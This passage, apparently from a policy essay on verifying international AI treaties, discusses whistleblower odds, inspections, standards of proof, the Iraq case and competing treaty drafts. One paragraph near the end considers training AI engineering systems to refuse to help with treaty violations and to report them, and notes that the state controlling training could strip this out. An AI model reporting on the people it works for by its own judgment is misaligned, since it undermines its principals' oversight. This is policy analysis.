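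When the inspectors interviewed Kamel, he also told them that he had ordered the destruction of all the banned weapons. In 2002 and early 2003, American officials cited his defection as evidence of how much Iraq had hidden, but left this part out. He could not correct them, because he had returned to Iraq in 1996 and been killed within days. Search teams found no stockpiles after the invasion. An inspectorate should therefore give its members a defector's full account, including the parts that weaken the case.

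Another Iraqi, codenamed Curveball, invented a story about mobile germ laboratories and told it to German intelligence. The United States presented the story to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Visitors could go to the institutes Pasechnik had named, but an unsuccessful search for Curveball's laboratories would not have disproved his story, because a laboratory on a lorry could be anywhere.

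A source with political aims can still be accurate. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an opposition group that wanted to overthrow Iran's government exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. IAEA inspectors then investigated and found that Iran had broken its obligations.

### How many people would have to stay silent?

A large AI project involves many potential sources. Baker and colleagues counted the people whom developers credited for three models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (including 85 "core contributors"), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists leave out most of the people who built the data centres or supplied the parts.

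If n people know about a violation and each has a probability p of reporting it, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| People who know | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 85 | 8% | 57% | 99% |
| 287 | 25% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 1,254 | 71% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Biopreparat had about 9,000 scientists and no defector emerged for 16 years, although these figures imply that a state could hardly keep a large project secret. If each scientist had had even a 0.1% chance of reporting in any given year, the chance of a year without a report would have been about one in 8,000. One defector in roughly 144,000 scientist-years suggests an annual probability nearer to one in 100,000 per scientist. At that rate, a project with 1,254 people would have only about a 1% chance of a report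 each year.

That comparison is probably too pessimistic for AI, since AI engineers change jobs and have colleagues abroad, and many of the 9,000 knew only their own part of the work. But it shows how far a state can lower p. The state can choose loyal people, keep them apart and threaten their families. If it cut a team of 287 to the 40 most reliable, each with a 0.1% chance of talking, the chance of a report would fall from 94% to 4%.

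The formula also assumes that each person decides independently whether to report. If the same security service watches them all, that assumption is wrong, and extra witnesses add little. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the service's control works, leaving each person a 0.01% chance of reporting, and a 50% chance that it fails, leaving each a 1.99% chance. The average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 287 people reports falls from 94% to 51%, and with 1,254 people it is only 56%.

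Nobody knows the probability, p, that a person who knows of wrongdoing in AI will report it. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries, most of them in the United States. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and 57–67% suffered retaliation. The wrongdoing lasted a median of three years in the cases where its length was known. The cases came from lists of famous whistleblowers, so they are very weak evidence of how many people knew something and said nothing.

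### Getting a report out safely

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect employees against their employer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that these protections are generally weaker for private-sector staff than for public employees, and that it is unclear whether AI rules would cover contractors. Better laws would help when a company has broken the rules and its government wants to know, but they would not help an engineer whose government ordered the violation.

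A whistleblower's first difficulty is sending the message. Baker and colleagues note that the usual tools for anonymous internet communication are not designed for people who may be on camera or whose computers the state has already compromised. They propose that the inspectorate run a secure office near the developer and that the agreement oblige the developer to send relevant staff there regularly. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that no one's visit would stand out. If each of 1,254 people came for 15 minutes a year, the visits would occupy one room for about eight weeks, which would cost little compared with most checks on hardware.

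An engineer may also see nothing to report, because a forbidden training run looks legal to somebody who assumes that the government has declared it. During the visit, staff could therefore read the parts of the declaration about their own work, on a supervised computer whose screen only they could see, and tell the inspectorate whether those parts were true. A state could send impostors or leave out the people who know most. To detect this, the inspectorate could test whether visitors understood the jobs they claimed to do, and compare the group with published papers and social media. Baker and colleagues accept that enough secrecy and loyalty might still defeat the arrangement.

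Anonymity is weaker in small groups. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) defines the protection sources need as the ability to deny responsibility because other explanations are possible. If 300 people knew about a training run, a leak leaves the security service with 300 suspects, but if five knew, it can interrogate all of them. Reducing the number of insiders (n) therefore also lowers the probability that each remaining insider reports (p).

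Rewards could raise p. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. According to Scher, it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. This formula would work badly for AI. The same share of New York's $1 million maximum fine for a first violation would be only $100,000 to $300,000, while OpenAI's Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A state that breaks an agreement may pay no fine at all, so governments would have to fund rewards in advance.

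Rewards also encourage false reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people. Many of the unrewarded tips may have been honest, but staff had to read them all, which by Beri and Baker's figures means at least 500 tips a year for each employee. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the allegation. That protects the accused fairly well, though it may discourage sources who know of something inspectors would struggle to confirm, such as research on a single server.

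Someone in an authoritarian country may care less about money than about getting out, and a state can hold relatives hostage. Scher therefore suggests guaranteeing asylum to the whistleblower's family as well. This would help only people who can reach a border or an embassy, and it would probably attract some invented stories, so a host country would need to check the evidence before announcing anything. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies partly on another motive, since people who work on a secret project may themselves fear what they are building. This is plausible because the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample often acted on moral grounds, but a state would try not to recruit anyone who felt that way.

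### Interviews and lie detection

An interview may draw out information from somebody who, unlike a whistleblower, had no intention of revealing it, as seems to have happened with the technical staff at Koltsovo in 1991. The inspectorate can also ask several people the same questions separately and compare the answers. It is hard for a group rehearsing a false story to prepare for questions about who fixed a broken server in March or why a project's budget doubled.

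Scher and Thiergart recommend holding interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety, and think a programme could be ready within a year. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect against inspectors seeking trade secrets, but it would also recreate the situation in Syria, where officials sat in on every interview. Baker and colleagues' scheme offers a better compromise, in which both sides agree on the permitted questions beforehand. Employees could then tell their government if an inspector asked anything else, so no official would need to be in the room.

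Reliable lie detectors would make interviews far more useful, but they do not exist. The CIA and the National Security Agency use polygraphs, which record signs such as pulse and sweating, to screen their staff. In 2003 the US National Research Council found that the evidence did not support polygraphs as a reliable screening tool. Suppose ten of 1,254 employees are hiding a violation, and a test flags 80% of liars and 10% of honest people. It would flag eight of the ten and about 124 honest colleagues, so only 6% of those flagged would be hiding anything.

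Scher would still fund research into better lie detection, arguing that even a weak signal can justify a closer look. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend this because of the potential for abuse, and their argument is stronger. A government that obtained a reliable lie detector to check an AI agreement could also use it on dissidents, and no treaty could make the technology unavailable again.

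Even without such a device, an agreement that restricts research gives governments an excuse to watch researchers. The 28 mechanisms that Scher lists include monitoring software on employees' computers and sting operations, and Scher warns that bad actors could use some of them for repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower channels carry less of this risk because they don't require monitoring researchers. Narrow rules and outside judges would help prevent abuse of the more intrusive measures in countries with independent courts, but they offer little protection elsewhere.

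### Intelligence agencies

Governments will spy on one another's AI projects whatever an agreement says. Scher points out that arms control treaties from SALT I, signed in 1972, to New START accepted this by barring each side from interfering with the other's national technical means. An intelligence agency may notice a payment for rented chips, intercept a message or recruit an engineer without the host state's permission. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, member states would do most of this work themselves and pass what they learned to a joint technical body.

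Baker and colleagues suggest that countries without strong intelligence agencies could rely on rivals to watch each other. A small state might trust the United States to expose Chinese cheating, and China to expose American cheating. This works if both are willing to speak up, which the Soviet case puts in doubt. The West organised no concerted response to Sverdlovsk, and it took a defector to alert political leaders to the wider Soviet programme. An agency may also keep quiet to protect its source, particularly if only a few people could have leaked the information.

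The inspected state also worries that inspectors are spies. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, partly as an excuse for obstruction, and now it had some evidence. The usual remedy is for intelligence agencies to give inspectors leads and get nothing back except the published findings. Baker and colleagues prefer to leave spying to national agencies, since authorising an international body to do it would expose states to a new threat. But inspectors who once worked for an agency may keep in touch with their old colleagues, so the separation will never fully reassure a suspicious host.

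### When AI systems do most of the research

All these methods depend on people knowing about the violation, and AI companies are trying to automate their researchers' work. If a project that once needed 287 people needed 20, and each still had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would fall from 94% to 18%. Each of the 20 would need a 13% chance of reporting to bring it back to 94%. A government would also find it much easier to pick 20 loyal people than 287.

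Scher argues that automating AI research would also make secret projects harder for intelligence agencies to detect. Today such a project needs both chips and experts. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the best models, so an agency can track many of them and notice unexplained career moves. Once AI systems can do the research, a state needs only the chips, and there would be no such moves to notice.

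Some human witnesses would remain, because people would still have to order the project, pay for it, build the data centre and replace broken parts. Baker and colleagues expect these groups to still be useful, but each group knows different things. A technician may know that a building is full of chips without knowing what they compute, so this kind of source is better at exposing a hidden site than forbidden research in a declared one.

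The AI systems might also become sources. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring developers to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. Such a system could read far more of a project's code than any employee, and it has no family to threaten. However, the state under suspicion may control the training, much as Russia's sports ministry controlled the Moscow laboratory. It could then remove the behaviour or cut off the reporting channel, though the few people who ordered and carried this out would still know.

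## Who runs the checks and who judges the evidence

In most agreements, a committee of governments decides whether evidence such as a defector's account or an odd power reading proves a violation, and what should happen next. Each government has its own allies and interests, so a state may be able to stop the committee from declaring a violation even when it cannot stop inspectors from finding one.

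### How the nuclear and chemical weapons bodies decide

IAEA inspectors report to the agency's director general, who reports to a Board of Governors made up of 35 member states. The Board, not the inspectors, judges whether a state has broken its commitments, and it decides most questions by a simple majority of the votes cast. A state under suspicion can defend itself before the Board, and it can also vote if it is a Board member.

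The IAEA's Board can report a state to the UN Security Council without proof that the state has diverted nuclear material. Under the standard inspection agreement, it is enough that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". This puts the risk of missing evidence on the inspected state, as Iran has found, but the Board can choose how strictly to apply the standard.

In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%. The IAEA's Board expressed serious concern but did not formally find South Korea non-compliant. The small quantity and the voluntary disclosure were good reasons for leniency, though South Korea's allies on the Board probably helped too. In 2011 the Board found Syria non-compliant over a building that Israel had bombed four years earlier and that the IAEA thought was "very likely" a nuclear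 reactor. Only 17 of the 35 members voted for the finding, but it passed because six voted against and the 11 abstentions did not count.

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits an accused state's influence by barring both it and the state that requested a challenge inspection from voting on whether to block the inspection. In 2018 the OPCW's members created a team to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. The team names a culprit when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" in its guilt, a lower standard than a criminal court would use. In April 2021, a year after the team first blamed the Syrian air force, members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for a government already under heavy sanctions.

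Both bodies can refer serious cases to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions on any country or authorise force. This route would not work against the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, because each can veto any resolution there.

A treaty between two states usually has no outside judge. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and Russia denied it. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty.

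### How sure is sure enough?

The right standard of proof depends on what will follow from a finding. Let A be the harm done by acting against an honest state, M the harm done by failing to act against a cheat, and P the probability that the state has cheated. Acting does less harm on average when P × M is greater than (1 − P) × A, which means

P > A / (A + M).

An unnecessary inspection does little harm. If it is a quarter as bad as missing a violation, a 20% chance of a violation justifies one. If wrongly imposed sanctions are as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is 50%, and if a mistaken military strike is nine times as bad, it is 90%. An agreement could therefore set a low standard of evidence for inspections and a much higher one for punishment.

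The same formula can justify recklessness. A government that considers a missed violation 99 times worse than a mistaken attack would attack if it thought the chance of a violation was just over 1%. Someone who believes that a secret AI project could kill everybody might well reason this way. Governments should therefore agree on the standard for using force before a crisis, when nobody has a particular suspect in mind.

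### Iraq, 2002–03

A high standard of proof does not help if governments badly overestimate P. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most also believed it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The next month the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and sent inspectors back after almost four years away.

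On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, reported that 218 inspections at 141 sites in Iraq had produced "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapon programme". The IAEA had also established that documents describing an Iraqi uranium deal with Niger were forgeries. A separate UN team under Hans Blix looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It found some empty chemical warheads and missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no active chemical or biological weapons programme.

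Blix's team could not account for everything Iraq had possessed. An Iraqi air force document suggested that Iraq had dropped 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, which left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unexplained. Blix told the Security Council in February that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," but that nobody could exclude the possibility either.

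The American and British governments did reach that conclusion. They failed to win the Security Council's backing for an attack, and invaded anyway on 20 March. In 2004 the American-led search team concluded that in 1991 Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons. A US presidential commission found in 2005 that intelligence analysts had effectively reversed the burden of proof. They had looked for evidence that Iraq did *not* have banned weapons, and had attributed the lack of evidence that it did to Iraqi deception.

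Suspicion of Iraq was reasonable, since it had hidden a nuclear programme before 1991, and Blix also suspected that it still had weapons. The mistake was to treat every inspection result as evidence of guilt, even a failure to find weapons, which was taken to show that Iraq was good at hiding them.

A better approach is for the accuser to say beforehand what inspectors should find if the accusation is true. Intelligence agencies suggested sites to Blix's team, and Blix later said that inspectors found anything at only three of them, and no weapons of mass destruction at any. Suppose the agencies had named 30 sites, each with a 20% chance of containing such weapons if their overall assessment was right. The chance of finding none would then be 0.8^30, or about one in 800. This overstates the evidence if several tips came from the same bad source, but so many failures should still have made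 the agencies doubt their assessment.

AI inspectors will face similar gaps when they count chips, and they should report any chips they cannot find as unaccounted for, not as in use.

### A treaty controlled by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed design for AI is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would fund the agreement and appoint the head of a technical body that would collect declarations and coordinate the monitoring. Either Council member could veto the body's decisions.

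Any party could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval, compared with up to 108 hours under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the meantime, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. The accuser and the accused would both have to approve the inspectors, and no country would face more than 20 of these inspections a year.

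Scher and colleagues say they modelled their inspection process on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they changed the voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object. Under the MIRI draft, it goes ahead only if the whole Council agrees, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. The same rule appears to apply to a finding that a member has broken the agreement. The draft would therefore bind every other country more tightly than the United States and China, whose compliance matters most.

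Two other provisions partly make up for this. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments, unfiltered, so that each could reach its own verdict. Declared data centres would also have permanent checks, which would not need a Council vote each time. If the technical body could not tell whether a site's chips were doing something forbidden, the owner would have to switch them off until the body could tell. This is a sensible response to ambiguous evidence, because a shutdown is reversible and nobody has to prove guilt first. But it could be expensive for honest owners, since today's tools would often leave the technical body unsure.

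An accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand extra monitoring, call for sanctions or require the country to give up chips. As a last resort, any party with "credible evidence" that somebody was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage or bomb the project, and the Council would review the attack afterwards. The accuser would not have to prove intent, because the draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

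Scher and colleagues argue that spelling out the threat makes it more effective and lets the treaty set limits on it. But credible evidence looks like much too weak a standard for attacking a country that may have nuclear weapons. The American and British governments also thought their evidence about Iraq was credible.

### A treaty run through national institutes

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less drastic treaty, under which development above a computing threshold could continue unless a model proved too dangerous. National AI safety institutes, such as Britain's, would set the threshold and test models during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, its government would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and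 management. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might carry out on-site inspections to reduce suspicion between states.

Several countries already have national AI safety institutes, whose staff can obtain security clearances that no foreign inspector would get. But the most sensitive tests may be possible only in a model's home country, so other governments would have to accept the results. The United States would have to rely on a Chinese institute's assessment of a Chinese model, much as the World Anti-Doping Agency once relied on the Moscow laboratory to test Russian athletes.

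China had no official AI safety institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. China still has no central body for AI safety, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a November 2026 article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. But the government has sent officials from two agencies to AI laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models.

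The forum post *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that truly independent regulators are unrealistic in China, but that competent and transparent ones are possible. It notes that the IAEA already inspects Chinese nuclear sites alongside Chinese agencies. This is a useful precedent for cooperation but a weak one for detecting cheating, because China, as a recognised nuclear weapons state, chooses which civilian sites to offer for inspection.

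The conditional treaty is also unclear about who bears the burden of proof. The developer bears it if the institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but the institutes bear it if a pause is required only when they "determine" that the model does pose one. The text does not settle what happens when an institute is unsure, which will be common because testing is still immature. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe.

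The researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues review also disagree about this. Luca Righetti wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers of a danger, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil think the developer should have to show its model is safe, as companies do in other high-risk industries, though they concede that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. Righetti's approach might let a dangerous model continue for lack of a suitable test, while a strict version of Miotti and Wasil's could stop nearly every advanced model.

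### The joint paper of November 2026

Twelve authors from China, the United States and Britain published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* on 24 November 2026 (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that somebody can check, and describes three complementary approaches to verification. Roughly, oversight-based verification involves people examining a developer, proof-based verification uses mathematical or cryptographic proof of a specific claim, and infrastructure-based verification uses evidence from chips and data centres.

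A committee would have more to argue about with some of these kinds of evidence than with others. Its members would accept an auditor's opinion only as far as they trusted the auditor. Chinese and American experts could each check a cryptographic proof on their own computers, so they would mainly have to agree on what it proved. Power readings fall in between, because both sides might accept the numbers and still disagree about what the chips were doing.

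Shih and colleagues aim to support dialogue and acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity. They also want research and development that both countries can trust. A tool that both had helped design would be harder for either to dismiss when it produced an unwelcome result. The paper gives officials a shared vocabulary, which they will need before they can negotiate details, but it does not commit either government to anything.

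### Finding and paying the inspectors

All these designs need people who understand AI. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, 95% of the mechanisms had the states inspect each other. In treaties with more members, 47% used inspectors from an international organisation. One reason for the difference is that 100 countries all inspecting one another would need 9,900 separate arrangements.

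The Uppsala analysis recommends that a multilateral AI treaty have a new international inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. Its figures show what governments chose but don't measure how well those choices worked. They suggest that an agreement between just the United States and China would probably begin with mutual inspections, and that an international staff would become more useful as other countries joined.

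Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, because governments are reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally. This would solve the problem of challenge inspections going unused, but only if the alarms were very reliable. An inspectorate that checked 100 data centres every day with a false alarm rate of 1% would get about 365 false alarms a year and would use up the MIRI draft's limit of 20 inspections in less than three weeks. Operators would need a chance to explain most alarms before inspectors were sent.

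Inspectors' pay is an awkward problem. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Two hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, compared with $20 million at $100,000 each. Governments could easily afford the difference, given that 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion. Persuading the members of an international organisation to pay its inspectors several times as much as its director would be harder.

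The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already drives away expertise. An AI inspector in year six may also be hoping for a job at one of the companies under inspection. Longer contracts and a paid waiting period before joining such a company would reduce this risk, but they would also make the work less attractive to people who want to keep building models.

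Who employs inspectors affects how far others trust them. Governments lent staff to the UN's first inspectorate in Iraq and went on paying many of them, which made Iraq's accusations of spying easier to believe. In 1999 the Security Council replaced that inspectorate with a body whose inspectors were UN employees, paid from Iraq's oil revenue. An AI inspectorate could similarly charge a fee on every advanced chip sold, so that no single government could threaten its budget.

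The proposals compare as follows:

| Design | Who carries out the checks | Who can start a short-notice inspection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | International staff | Any member, unless three-quarters of the council object | Governments have never used it |
| Scher and colleagues | A technical body, the United States and China | The United States and China together | Either can block an inspection of itself |
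| Scholefield and colleagues | National institutes, private auditors and perhaps an international body | Not specified | Institutes judge their own countries' models |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | A new international organisation | A member state or an automatic alarm | False alarms, and recruiting skilled staff |

### What each side might accept first

Some supporters of verification in the U.S. and China think it can come before trust. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), pointing out that the two sides in the Cold War agreed to arms control without first trusting each other.

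Dong also explains that China might reject American tests because US institutions largely write the standards for US products, and terms such as "frontier threshold" can protect American companies as well as the public. Dong proposes that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere first decide together which abilities to test and what evidence to require. In Washington, the Institute for Progress wants the US and Chinese governments to use their dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI ability and to prepare verification measures. The Center for American Progress called for a joint statement from Trump and Xi as part of an effort to gain time for safety work.

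Other analysts think a binding treaty is out of reach for now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said a formal agreement might be "near impossible" but was also unnecessary at this stage, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Sacks said it would be enough for the two presidents to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries.

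The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests limited exchanges about new threats and ways to test for them, with unofficial experts handling the less sensitive subjects. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes groups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists to handle incidents. Neither proposal would require the United States or China to admit an inspector.

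David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejects commitments to slow AI down. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press. He is largely right that we can't verify today whether anyone is training AI in secret. But *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, concluded that checks on AI work in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. If the lack of verification is the main objection, funding research on these checks is the obvious first step, and it would not slow American companies down.

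Any limit on AI favours whoever is ahead when it starts, which is a lasting obstacle. Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. American critics fear that a limit would give China time to close the gap, and Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its lead under their draft. An incident channel avoids this problem because it does not limit anyone's models, which is probably why the two governments agreed on it first.

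An article in Lawfare suggests checking compliance with a US-China treaty through computations that keep each side's data private. The two countries could try this on a published model first, then let each other's experts attack the system. Because this trial would use no real secrets, it might be an acceptable start for people worried about espionage.

Others worry about concentrating power in the inspectorate or in the governments behind it. Under the MIRI draft, two governments would control a system that monitors researchers' jobs and allows chips to be shut down remotely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the potential for authoritarian abuse but think the present course is worse, because if a company built superintelligence, between one and ten people might end up controlling it. This is a serious argument for some kind of public control, but not proof that this much surveillance is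 necessary. Critics could more easily accept checks on chips and data centres than checks on individual researchers.

Smaller countries may ask why they should join an agreement that two other countries run. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA and OPCW attract members partly by helping them with peaceful uses of nuclear energy and chemistry. An AI agreement could similarly offer members access to computing power or safe AI applications.

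Even the MIRI draft would start with modest steps. In its first stage, the United States and China would declare that they will not be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, publish limited information about their chips and begin research on verification. The next steps would be advance notice of large training runs and yearly confidential reports on the most important AI systems. The treaty sceptics propose much of this too, so the two camps could work together for some time before they had to decide whether a binding limit should follow.
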